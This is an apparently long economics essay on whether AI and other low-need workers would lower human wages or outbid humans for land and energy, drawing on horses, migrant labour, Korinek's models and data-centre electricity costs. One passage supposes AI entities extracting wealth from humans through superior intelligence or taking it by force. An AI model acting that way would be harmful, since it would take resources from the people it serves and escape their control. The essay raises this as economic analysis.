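These models differ mainly in whether machines and humans are interchangeable and whether the supply of something they both need is fixed. The table shows four simple economies in which the number of humans (H) is set at 1 and the number of machines (M) grows from 0 to 100 per human.

| | Nothing is fixed | A fixed factor limits output |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and humans are interchangeable | Output = M + H. The wage stays at 1. | Output = √(M + H). The wage falls from 0.5 to 0.05. |
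| Each adds something the other cannot | Output = (√M + √H)². The wage rises from 1 to 11. | Output = √M + √H. The wage stays at 0.5. |

The wage falls only when workers are interchangeable and a factor is fixed. In the bottom right economy, the two forces happen to cancel, but with other numbers the wage could rise or fall.

*What about the horses* argues that AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for labour, because it would have to replace people at the same rate in every task. An AI that can replace a thousand software engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute.

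Machines' uneven ability across tasks helps for a time, but Restrepo's model shows why it may not last. His machines also need different amounts of computing for different tasks, yet adding more of them eventually stops raising the wage (the top left of the table). Uneven ability can't keep wages rising if machines can do every task with a finite amount of computing. For wages to keep rising with the number of machines, people must go on wanting something that no amount of computing can provide.

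### Would people keep paying for humans?

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026) that when AI makes something cheap, people spend the money they save on other things, some of which will be work done by humans. A concert by a human pianist is an obvious example. Demand for human labour would vanish only if every product lost all its human work, including the work of suppliers, drivers and cleaners.

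In his example, AI takes over 85% of the economy completely. The other 15% of spending goes to services such as elder care, teaching and live performance, and human labour makes up at least 30% of their cost. Labour then still receives at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of all income.

The 4.5% is a lower bound only if one accepts the 15% and the 30%, neither of which was measured. In many economic models, labour now receives about two thirds of income, so the economy would have to grow about fifteenfold before a 4.5% share matched labour's current total income. But a small share can support rising wages if it is stable. In one version of Hanson's model, work that only humans can do keeps 5% of output. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise by about 30% a year instead of halving every two years.

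On whether the share will be stable, Albrecht points out that people spend more on services as they get richer. He cites research that credits rising incomes with over 75% of the long shift from farming to manufacturing to services, and price changes with the rest. He also cites experiments in which people valued an artwork more when others could not have it, by 44% if a human made it and 21% if AI made it.

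The past growth in spending on healthcare and education is limited evidence that people prefer human workers, because only humans could provide these services at the time. People wanted to be healthy and educated, and they might have chosen a safer machine over a human surgeon if one had existed. The art experiments test the preference for humans more directly, but art is a small market.

The economist Philip Trammell addresses this problem in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starting with how strong the case for human services could be. Suppose machine-made goods can give someone at most ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. A poor person would buy only machine-made goods. But someone already getting nearly all ten units would gain almost nothing from doubling their machine-made goods, and would spend the next dollar on a human service such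 as a concert. If machine-made goods became plentiful enough, nearly all income could go to human workers.

Trammell thinks human wages will probably not fall below the cost of living, because machines will also invent new goods. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. Many people still like it, but companies kept inventing alternatives. Making more of one rival drink would not have had the same effect.

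He adds that enjoying human work takes time that people could spend on machine-made experiences, which may be much better. People might eventually decline to attend a human concert even for free. Human services also compete with other scarce things that rich people want, such as beaches and historical artefacts. Some rich people may prefer to compete for status by owning the most capital, which creates no jobs if machines build the capital.

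Albrecht replies that new goods would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. That is true of a fall to exactly zero, but a fall from 4.5% to 0.1% would be nearly as bad for most workers. Trammell's figures also give reason to doubt that 4.5% is a safe minimum. Arts, entertainment and recreation, where the human is most clearly part of the product, make up 1.1% of American output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Much of that pay might also go to a few stars, an objection Restrepo makes about sport and art.

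However, Trammell's argument is about labour's share of income, and wages can rise while that share falls. Coca-Cola's share fell by a little over 1% a year. If the share of spending on human services fell at that rate in an economy growing by 3% a year, total spending on them would still rise. AI might invent new goods much faster than drinks companies did, but it would probably also make the economy grow faster. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that computers perform a huge number of tasks but account for a small share of the economy because each task is so cheap. Machines could therefore do most of the work without accounting for most of the spending.

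Trammell thinks wages would rise in the simplest models, even if machines could do everything people can. He points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero, especially if machine-made experiences became so good that human services were no longer worth the time.

### The speed of the change

Wages can also fall for a while when machines take over jobs faster than the economy can build the capital that makes the remaining human work valuable. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this process. Automation at first raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive while many tasks still need people. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. In one example, wages keep rising until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon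 afterwards drop by about 85%.

They simulated full automation taking 20 years and taking five. In both cases, wages collapse before machines can do everything (after about three years in the faster case), while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. With the values they chose, wages settle at a little over a third of their starting level. A $40 wage would fall to about $14, a severe loss but still above the $7.50 in the insurance example. The exact level means little, because the model simply assumes that one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour in every automated task.

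The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs an input whose supply can't grow, such as minerals. In Korinek and Suh's model, a tenth of the economy's income went to minerals, and some tasks were always left for humans, though fewer each year. Wages peaked after about ten years, then fell towards the lowest return investors would accept for owning a machine, plus the cost of wear. That sum corresponds to the 50 cents in the insurance example. But faster technical progress raised wages in the model, as did reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests.

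Restrepo finds that how quickly wages change also depends on what is delaying automation. If computing power is the bottleneck, companies automate one job at a time and wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful but automation requires a better algorithm, a whole occupation can lose its wage premium as soon as someone finds one. The shortages of chips and grid connections that the IEA describes suggest that computing power is at least part of the bottleneck today.

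A temporary fall in wages could still do permanent harm. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI automates a large fraction of tasks within a few years but leaves many that are much harder to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again. A household without savings might have to sell its home in the meantime, and it would not get the home back when wages rose.

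## Have cheaper workers driven out others before?

History offers a partial check on these models. Tractors replaced horses on American farms in about forty years. Writers in industrial Britain, and later union leaders in the American West, predicted that poor migrants would similarly displace existing workers, but they were mostly wrong. Tractors were also the only newcomers of the three that really needed fewer resources.

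### Horses and tractors

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made more work for horses. A horse towing a canal barge can move about fifty times the load it can pull in a cart, yet England's demand for horses held steady or grew, because people shipped far more goods once shipping was cheap. Railways destroyed some jobs at once. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, but by 1833 only one did. But horses were still needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. These examples come from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that uses horses to test economists' reasons for optimism about human work.

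The petrol engine replaced working horses and mules on American farms. Their number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and fewer than 3 million remained by 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief cited this decline as an example of what he thought technology would do to human workers. His warning looked plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment has mostly been well below that level since. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because anyone who predicted before 1900 that machines would replace working horses would also have seemed wrong for decades.

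Tractors spread slowly by one measure and quickly by another:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

Horses lasted so long partly because early tractors could do only some of the work that horses did. A tractor of 1915 could plough an empty field but could not weed between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could work between the rows. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer first fitted in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

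Horses also got cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, which made horses worth keeping for longer. Prices fell even where there were hardly any tractors. In the region from Kentucky down to Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of horses had halved in five years because northern farms and cities no longer needed theirs. Tractor dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South.

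Breeders cut back on raising horses long before farmers stopped using them. It takes about three years to raise a colt, and a breeder will do it only if a grown horse sells for more than it costs to rear. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of sale price to rearing cost "Dobbin's q", a pun on a measure from finance. They found that a permanent 10% fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by 7 to 9%. By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power that farmers were adding. The average age of a draft animal rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

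Subsistence cost includes the cost of raising a replacement. As horses' work lost value, it could still pay for a grown horse's feed after it could no longer pay for raising another horse. The population therefore fell mostly because fewer horses were born. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and many farmers kept their old animals out of affection.

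### A horse that costs more than it earns

Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work, and the essay uses an example to explain why. In one day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton for five miles). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

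A farmer who has one horse and one tractor, and three acres to plough every day, should give one acre to the horse. The tractor can then haul 30 ton-miles instead of 20, so the horse's work is worth what the extra 10 ton-miles earn. Suppose haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep. The horse brings in $2 a day, so the farmer keeps it. If more tractors and lorries push the price of haulage down to 10 cents, the horse brings in only $1 and loses the farmer 50 cents a day, even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

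But tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and once the horse was gone, the farmer could use that land for something else. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. A horse could still plough as much as before, so the value of its work must have fallen faster than the cost of keeping it, and it isn't obvious why.

A reader of the essay raised this puzzle, and its author guessed that the other costs of keeping a horse were decisive. Tractors did not reduce the cost of a stable, a vet or the farmer's time. If feed is half of the $1.50 in the example, halving its price lowers the daily cost to about $1.12, still more than the $1 the horse earns. If feed were the whole cost, the horse would cost 75 cents, less than it earns, and the farmer would still use it.

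The evidence for this explanation is thin. The author took the estimate that feed was half or less of daily upkeep from a chatbot, while Olmstead and Rhode call feed the major expense. But the farmer's time also seems to have mattered a great deal, judging by their labour figures. By 1944, tractors were saving American farmers about 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917–21, and 45% of that saving came from having fewer animals to look after. Farm wages also rose steeply during the Second World War, making each hour of care more expensive. Horses also need food and care on days when they don't work, while an idle tractor burns no fuel.

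Something similar could happen to people if artificial minds made food very cheap but did much less to reduce the cost of housing or childcare. Wages could then fall below the cost of living even as groceries got cheaper every year. The essay concedes that advanced AI might reduce costs much more broadly than tractors did, which would weaken the analogy.

### How people differ from horses

By 1960 tractors had removed the need for about 1.7 million American farm workers, equal to 24% of those who remained on farms. Unlike a horse, a farmhand could learn to drive a tractor or look for work in a factory or an office. Better tools can also make people more productive, whereas the equipment that made horses more productive probably improved little after 1910.

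The essay includes a rough model of how much this second difference might help. Investors can buy equipment for people to use or autonomous machines. As the autonomous machines improve, investors move money into them, and each person has less equipment to work with. If capital receives a third of the income from human-operated production, wages fall unless people's tools improve at least a third as fast as the autonomous machines. If those machines improved by 10% a year, the tools would have to improve by 3.3%. If the tools improved by only 2%, wages would fall by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years.

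This makes human work safer than the work of horses, but still not safe. The model also leaves out work that people specifically want a human to do. Horses kept a few jobs for which people specifically wanted a horse, such as racing and pony rides, and by 1999 American farms had more horses than in 1960, almost all of them for recreation. This kind of demand did eventually grow, but it replaced only a fraction of the demand for horses' labour.

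The most important difference between humans and the horses that tractors replaced is that humans can own land and shares. When tractors made farming more productive, the gains went to farmers, landowners and people who bought food. Humans who own land or shares could likewise receive some of the gains from cheaper workers, even without a job.

### Irish workers in industrial Britain

In *Chartism* (1839), the essayist Thomas Carlyle wrote that Irish labourers would do any job that needed only strength, for wages that would buy potatoes, and that English labourers had to match those terms or go without work. Friedrich Engels agreed in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), arguing that Irish competition would gradually force English wages and living standards down to the Irish level. Both men described Irish people with contempt, though Engels thought Carlyle was too harsh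 about the Irish character.

Engels also noticed a limit to the argument. A man who slept in a stable and had no settled home would make a poor mill-hand, so mill owners had to pay enough for their workers to live better than that.

The number of Irish-born people in Britain rose from about 419,000 in 1841 to 727,000 in 1851, after the Great Famine (Cummins and Ó Gráda, 2024, *The Irish in England*). Most who came before the Famine were unskilled labourers in the slums of cities such as Liverpool, Manchester and Glasgow. In 1986 the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson used a model of the whole British economy to estimate the effects of Irish immigration. He concluded that it explained little of the slow growth in real wages or the rise in inequality, and was not an important cause of rapid industrialisation.

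One likely reason the effect was small is that Irish migrants were a small share of Britain's workers. Irish-born people made up about 3.5% of the population in 1851. Suppose they were 5% of workers, since migrants are more likely to be of working age. In the wage formula that Barnett uses, with the same illustrative exponent of 0.6, adding 5% to the workforce while everything else stays the same lowers wages by about 2%. English labourers who competed directly with Irish migrants on the Liverpool docks could have lost much more than that, and a national average would not show it. But a few hundred thousand migrants were too few to push wages across the country down to the cost of a potato diet.

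Living cheaply did not make the Irish rich either. Cummins and Ó Gráda traced people with Irish surnames through records of wealth at death. They counted a surname as Irish if at least a fifth of the adults who had it in the 1911 census of England and Wales were born in Ireland, as 26% of Murphys were. From the mid-nineteenth century to 2018, people with these surnames were on average 50% poorer than the English. Until the mid-twentieth century, their children were also about 25% more likely to die in infancy.

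The gap was widest in the North of England. The version of *The Irish in England* on the London School of Economics' website reports that Irish people there had a quarter of their English neighbours' wealth in the nineteenth century and about 70% by 1992. Surnames fail to identify perhaps a fifth of Irish migrants, who probably did better than the rest, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Census data from 2021 suggest that the gap may soon close, but the Irish, who supposedly had the advantage of needing less, were poorer than the English for well over a century.

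### Chinese workers in the American West

American unions made the same argument about Chinese immigrants, with rice in place of potatoes. *Excerpt from Meat vs. Rice* (Gompers and Gutstadt, 1902) comes from a racist pamphlet that the American Federation of Labor published to demand an extension of the Chinese Exclusion Act. The 1882 Act barred Chinese labourers from entering the United States and Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens. The pamphlet closes with an 1879 speech by Senator James Blaine, who said that competition with men who could live on rice would "bring down the beef-and-bread man to the rice standard".

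Samuel Gompers, the federation's president, and his co-author Herman Gutstadt denied any prejudice, but the passages reprinted in History Matters' *A Clear and Present Danger* include an official report that likened the lives of people in San Francisco's Chinatown to those of vermin. *Truth versus Fiction, Justice versus Prejudice*, a rebuttal from the time, accused the unions of appealing to the public's "baser passions". Gompers and Gutstadt conceded that Chinese workers preferred high wages to low ones. They claimed that the workers accepted low pay to take over whole trades, which is a different argument from saying that the workers needed less.

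*The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development* (Long, Medici and colleagues, 2024) tests whether white workers gained when Chinese workers left. It follows counties in eight western states from 1850 to 1940. In half of these counties, Chinese residents made up more than about 4% of the population in 1880, and the Act should have affected these counties most. If both halves would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any gap that opened after 1882 measures the effect of the Act and of later laws that reinforced it. The comparison adjusts for railways and mines, which had attracted many Chinese workers.

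The Act reduced the number of Chinese workers in the more affected counties by 64%. But it also reduced the number of white male workers there by 28% and manufacturing output by 62%. The West was growing fast, with the average county in the study going from about 4,100 white residents in 1880 to 39,100 in 1940, so these figures mean slower growth, not a decline. The effects were still visible in 1940, when the data end.

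Long and colleagues tested whether the western counties that attracted Chinese workers would have slowed down even without the Act. They identified which features predicted a large Chinese population in a western county, then looked for eastern counties with the same features. Hardly any Chinese people lived in the East, so the Act should have made little difference there. Those eastern counties grew faster than others after 1880, which makes it less likely that something other than the Act held back the western ones.

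Chinese workers were hard to replace partly because contractors hired them out in whole teams that arranged their own food and housing, so an employer who lost the workers lost that organisation too. Skilled Chinese and white workers also seem to have made each other more productive. Among the more affected counties, those where 3% of Chinese workers had been skilled lost 38% more white workers than those where none had been. Long and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

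### Who lost from exclusion?

The study gives good evidence that exclusion slowed the growth of the West, but less evidence about how it affected the pay of white workers who already lived there. The Act had no clear effect on the number of western-born white men working in the West, and it increased the number of them who were miners. The 28% fall came from men born elsewhere, many of whom would have moved west if its economy had grown faster. They lost an opportunity to work there, which is different from losing a job to a cheaper worker or regaining one after exclusion.

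The census also did not record wages before 1940, so Long and colleagues gave each man a score equal to the typical 1950 income for his occupation. They found that white workers' scores fell by 4%. This measure misses any rise in pay for a labourer who stayed in the same job. Long and colleagues cite a 2023 working paper by Hoi, which followed American-born men between censuses and found that low-skilled wages rose after Chinese workers left. Some white workers probably gained, although most workers and the economy as a whole did not.

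Feigenbaum (2024), who discussed the study at an immigration economics conference, raised several other doubts. Western counties are huge and their borders changed, so comparing towns might be more accurate. Income scores are known to be unreliable for farmers. He also asked whether the missing migrants stayed in the East, as Long and colleagues believe, or went elsewhere in the West. The study found no sign that workers moved to neighbouring counties, but they could have gone further.

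His most technical concern is about counties with no workers of a given kind. The study measures proportional changes, which cannot be calculated from zero, so it adds one to each number first. A county that goes from no Chinese barbers to one then counts as much as a county that goes from 99 to 199. This could distort the results for small industries. It matters less for the number of factories, where a method that does not add one also finds a large fall. Estimates of that fall from the two methods range from 54% to 69%.

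### Would artificial minds be more like migrants or tractors?

Irish and Chinese migrants needed about as much food for a day's work as anyone else. The Irish ate potatoes because they were poor. Chinese workers consumed little partly because they sent much of their pay to China, as Long and colleagues explain in a summary for the Cato Institute. A man who supports a family abroad cannot accept a wage that covers only his own food, so his diet was a poor guide to the lowest wage he could accept. Artificial minds would be different because they can actually need less and have no families to support.

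Migrants were also limited in number. Chinese men were 12% of the male workforce in the western counties in 1880, and laws and distance kept their number from growing much further. Neither migration is evidence of what would happen if the number of workers grew a thousandfold, as copying might allow.

It is harder to judge whether artificial minds would complement human workers. AI often does today, because someone has to decide what an agent should work on and check the result. But railways complemented horses for most of a century, and farmers with early tractors still needed a team of horses for the jobs the tractors could not do. Farms stopped needing the horses when engineers fixed the tractor's remaining weaknesses one by one. The fact that people and AI work well together now is therefore weak evidence that they will in twenty years. It would be more reassuring to find important tasks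 that AI has consistently failed to learn, or that people refuse to hand over.

Augmented humans could not be copied, so they would resemble the migrants much more closely. If the migrant cases are any guide, augmented humans would pose little threat to unenhanced workers in general, though workers in the same trade might lose some pay.

The last difference is what the newcomers buy. Migrants who earned more wanted better food, clothes and homes, which other workers supplied. Long and colleagues found that western industries selling to distant customers suffered about as much as the rest, so the loss of Chinese customers cannot explain most of the damage. This demand may therefore matter less than one would expect. But artificial minds would provide even less of it, because they would probably spend much of any money they had on chips, electricity and sites for data centres.

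## Would humans be outbid for land and energy?

The argument about low-need persons involves competition for land as well as low wages. People who own their homes and some farmland can live on very little pay, but people who rent must match whatever anyone else offers for the same site. The argument also claims that artificial minds, or the companies that run them, would offer more than humans can. Anton Korinek's 2018 model covers both wages and competition for land, because the same scarce land limits wages and supports both humans and artificial minds.

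### Two populations on one supply of land

In Korinek's simplest version, humans and machines use a fixed amount of land to produce a single good, which both then consume:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output. T is the amount of land, though it can stand for energy or any other fixed factor. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how much work each human and each machine does. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, landowners collect a share α of output as rent, and workers receive the rest.

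Each human needs s_h units of output, and each machine needs s_m. Both populations are Malthusian, growing or shrinking with what their members receive.

Suppose that humans own all the land and there are no machines yet. The human population grows until output just covers what everyone needs:

s_h L_h = T^α × (A_h L_h)^(1−α)

The humans do A_h L_h units of work, so dividing both sides by that amount shows that output per unit of work is s_h/A_h. A worker is paid only the fraction 1−α of this, because the rest is rent. The first machine would do A_m units of work and earn (1−α) × A_m × s_h/A_h. Adding it pays if it earns more than s_m, which means that

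(1−α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

Whether machines enter therefore depends on the ratio of their productivity to their needs, not on their needs alone. A machine that needs half as much as a human but does a third of the work would not enter.

The factor 1−α makes the test harder for newcomers, because humans live on both pay and rent, while a newcomer without land has only pay. If α is 0.3, a newcomer who works as well as a human must need at least 30% less than a human to pass the test.

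The smaller people that Liao and colleagues proposed would fail this test. In their largest estimate, a shorter woman's metabolic rate falls by 18%. Even if everything else she needed fell by as much, the left side of the test would be 0.7/0.82, or about 0.85, and the right side would be 1, so a landowner would gain nothing by bringing in workers like her.

But augmented humans would rarely start without land, since they would be born into families that already had some. A small group who needed 18% less and inherited the usual amount of land would have income to spare. In the model, they could grow to two and a half times their original number on that land, without taking anyone else's, before their income fell to what they needed.

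### Who collects the rent

Machines' needs could be far more than 30% below the human level. Suppose that α is 0.3, there is one unit of land, a machine does as much work as a human, and a human needs 1 unit of output while a machine needs 0.1. Without machines, the human population is 1 (representing, say, a million or a billion people), and each person receives 0.7 in wages and 0.3 in rent.

The table shows where the two populations settle once machines arrive, depending on how much of the rent goes to humans.

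| Humans' share of the rent | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, before machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 31 | 625 | 94 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 24 | 1,244 | 149 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 1,946 | 201 | 0.07 |
| 1.45% | 1 | 2,123 | 213 | 0.07 |
| 0% | 0 | 2,154 | 215 | 0.07 |

Once there are machines, no human can live on wages, whoever owns the land. If machines own all the land, they multiply until each one receives pay worth 7% of what a human needs and rent worth another 3%. A human could do the same work for the same pay, but would earn only that 7%.

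Whether humans receive rent determines whether 31 of them can be supported or none. Machines make the land so much more productive that total rent rises from 0.3 to between 28 and 65. If humans kept 1.45% of that rent, they could support as many people as before the machines came.

The 31 humans in the second row are individually no better off than the one human in the first, because the model is Malthusian. If the population instead stayed at 1, that person would receive about 28 times what he or she needs by keeping all the rent, or about six times by keeping 10% of it.

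The 1.45% figure is probably too low for a real economy. The model has only one good, so the cost of keeping a human alive can't rise relative to the cost of running a machine. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) suggests that computers, robots and human labour may get cheaper relative to other things, while housing, energy and food get more expensive. People need land to live on and to grow food. If they needed 5% of it and owned 1.45%, they would have to rent the difference at more than 200 times the old price.

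### Three conditions for human survival

Korinek also considers an economy with many goods and a more general formula for output. He states that if machines keep getting more productive, both the human marginal product and the number of humans go to zero unless one of three conditions holds. He calls this the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population".

1. *Machines have no property rights.* Humans then own all the land and collect all the rent, as in the second row of the table. Human wages still head towards zero in the simple version of the model, because one human does the work of an ever smaller fraction of a machine, but humans can live on rent.

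2. *Machines have no use for the scarce inputs that humans need.* If machines ran only on desert sunlight and sand, and humans needed only fertile valleys, neither would push up the other's costs. The condition is demanding, because none of the fixed factors behind the goods that humans consume may be valuable to machines. Energy alone probably breaks it, since farms need fuel and fertiliser.

3. *Machines cannot do without human labour.* Human workers must be essential for making at least one thing that is essential to machines. A taste for human pianists does not count if the audience is human.

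The first condition protects humans as a group. A person who owns no land and has no claim on anyone else's rent earns 0.1 in the second row but needs 1. Whether such people survive depends on how humans share the rent among themselves, which the model leaves out.

It also seems stricter than necessary, since humans need only 1.45% of the rent in the table. If machines became ten times as productive, rent would grow so much that humans would need less than 0.01% of it. Korinek presumably assumes that once machines can own land, they will keep acquiring it, so that no human share is safe. The question is then whether humans would keep what they have.

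Checking AI systems is one kind of work that might meet the third condition. Korinek (2024) argues that only humans can be the final judges of whether these systems behave as humans want, so some people may always be needed to check them. But this work is essential to humans, and becomes essential to machines only if law or engineering stops them from operating without it. Korinek expects most of the remaining human jobs to erode, possibly including this one.

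### How humans might lose their land

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how the change might happen over time. At first, most people would welcome it. Most of the scarce inputs that AI needs, such as silicon, are of little use to households, so AI puts only modest pressure on the prices people care about. People whose skills lose value suffer, but humanity as a whole gains from cheap and productive machines. Programmers and owners of intellectual property do especially well. (Coding agents now compete with programmers, so that example has aged badly.)

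As AI entities multiply, they start to compete for land and energy, and the prices of both rise faster than most people's incomes. Korinek adds that what machines buy gets cheaper faster than what humans buy, because goods for humans take more human labour to make. In the same economy, machines would therefore see fast growth and high returns on their savings, while humans would see much less of either.

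Eventually, people cut back so far that their numbers fall. Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect this to look like a famine. People in rich countries choose how many children to have, and they want to give each child space, an education and good prospects. If enough couples decide that they cannot afford to do this for two children, the population shrinks even though everyone has plenty to eat.

If machines priced families out of having children, the population decline would be slow and hard to recognise. With 1.5 children per woman, a population halves in about two generations. Birth rates in most rich countries were already below replacement before AI could have affected them much, so a further fall would not by itself show that machines were the cause.

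A low birth rate can also make landowning families richer, because fewer heirs means more rent for each, as in the example where the population stays at 1. Having fewer children does little to raise the children's wages in families without land, because there are so many machines that a slightly smaller human workforce barely changes the total supply of labor.

But landowners would have to resist selling, and Korinek and Stiglitz think many would be tempted, because AI entities may be more patient and may earn more from the same land. Suppose a field brings its owner $1,000 a year. An owner who wants a 5% return values it at $20,000. A buyer content with 2% would pay up to $50,000 for the same income, or up to $100,000 if it could earn $2,000 a year from the field.

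Selling at that price need not ruin her family. If she invests the $100,000 at 2%, she earns twice what the field paid her. Her grandchildren lose out if she or her children spend the money. The argument therefore depends less on whether humans sell land than on whether they save the proceeds and invest them in assets that rise in value along with land. People who have to sell because their wages have collapsed are unlikely to be able to do that.

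Korinek and Stiglitz propose stopping humans from selling assets such as land to AI entities, or paying humans an income that keeps pace with prices. These measures would protect only people who start with land or can rely on the state. AI entities also might not need to buy anything. Korinek notes that they could use superior intelligence to extract wealth from humans, or take it by force. He gives computer viruses as an example of software that already obtains resources without paying for them.

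### Could land and energy stop being scarce?

Expensive land encourages people to use less of it, as Korinek (2024) illustrates with skyscrapers. He suggests that high prices may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth, and he expects better ways of obtaining energy and raw materials, such as nuclear fusion.

In his model, a single improvement of this kind raises wages only temporarily, because both populations then grow until wages are back where they started. To keep wages up, land-saving innovation would have to keep outpacing population growth. It did so for two centuries, partly because people chose to have fewer children, but only humans were multiplying then, and machines could multiply much faster.

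Energy use has more room to grow. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1% of what Earth receives from the sun, but the world uses about 20 terawatts and receives roughly 174,000, so the share is closer to 0.01%. At 3% growth a year, human use would take about 300 years to match all of that sunlight. At 18% a year, the whole economy's eventual growth rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, it would take about 55 years. Crops also need sunlight, so energy production would compete with farming well before then.

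Energy collected in space would postpone this limit. It would not create more sites in London, but machines could move closer to the energy much more easily than humans could, since they don't need air or food. If most machines moved, the second condition might nearly hold. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, is more pessimistic about the very long run. He imagines AI systems bidding up the price of land throughout the solar system, because they can turn the land's materials into computers, until humans cannot earn enough to buy food.

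Competition for farmland is negligible today. Solar farms covering about 22,000 square kilometres, less than 0.05% of the world's farmland, could supply all the electricity that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Data centres would have to use about 2,000 times that much electricity before the solar farms needed all the world's farmland. Some sites, such as those near power lines and cities, will become scarce much sooner.

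Machine owners could also choose to limit the number of machines. If the machines in the worked example stopped at ten per human, the wage would be 0.34 instead of 0.07. But each additional machine would then earn 0.34 and cost 0.1, so every owner would have a reason to add one. The limit would not last long even if nearly every owner respected it. If one machine in a thousand belonged to an owner who doubled his stock every year, his machines would outnumber all the others within ten years.

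### Have data centres raised household electricity bills?

Electricity is the first scarce input for which AI and households compete on a large scale. Data centres use about 4.5% of American electricity, and a national laboratory expects that share to reach between 9.5% and 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The buyers are companies that mostly sell services to humans, not artificial persons buying power for themselves, but the effect on household bills is the same.

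More demand for electricity can lower its price by spreading the cost of the grid over more kWh. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells a billion kWh, so the grid costs 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 250 million kWh and the existing grid can handle it, the grid cost drops to 8 cents per kWh. Households then save money if the extra demand raises the cost of generating power by less than 2 cents per kWh.

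Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that the growth of data centres in the United States between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6%. Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap, so they used the length of the highways that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state to isolate the effect of data centres. They argue that, after adjusting for population and economic output, the plan affects today's electricity prices only through the data centres it helped to attract.

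That assumption is hard to check. The highway plan also only weakly predicts where data centres are located, although Watten and colleagues used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. They warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that power companies largely fund.

Other local comparisons have found small increases or none. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small rise in rates after the first data centre arrived in a county. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (2026), from Rutgers University, describes a study of 22,834 ZIP codes in 24 states. Typical monthly bills through 2024 were about $2.09 higher near a data centre, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted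 for other factors and compared whole utility territories.

But comparing places with and without data centres misses any price rise that affects both. New Jersey has 50 of the data centres in the Rutgers study, while Virginia has 552. Both states belong to PJM, a wholesale electricity market covering 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and households across the region share the cost.

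For the year starting in June 2025, the auction price jumped from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, and New Jersey's household bills rose by 17 to 20%. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the increase in the auction price to data centres. If the auction caused the whole rise in bills, as the Rutgers researchers believe, data centres added roughly 11 to 13% to those bills. Most of those data centres were in other states. The data in both the Rutgers study and the one by Watten and colleagues end before the rise.

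The costs have kept growing. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four auctions, according to the monitor's figures (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Utility Dive (2026) reported that these charges made up 9% of PJM's wholesale price in the year through July, or about 1 cent per kWh. That figure leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of power lines.

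The total wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by 50.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). Data centres account for only some of this increase. About a third of it came from the auctions, and the monitor attributes only part of that third to data centres. Most of the rest came from higher energy prices, which also depend on factors such as fuel costs.

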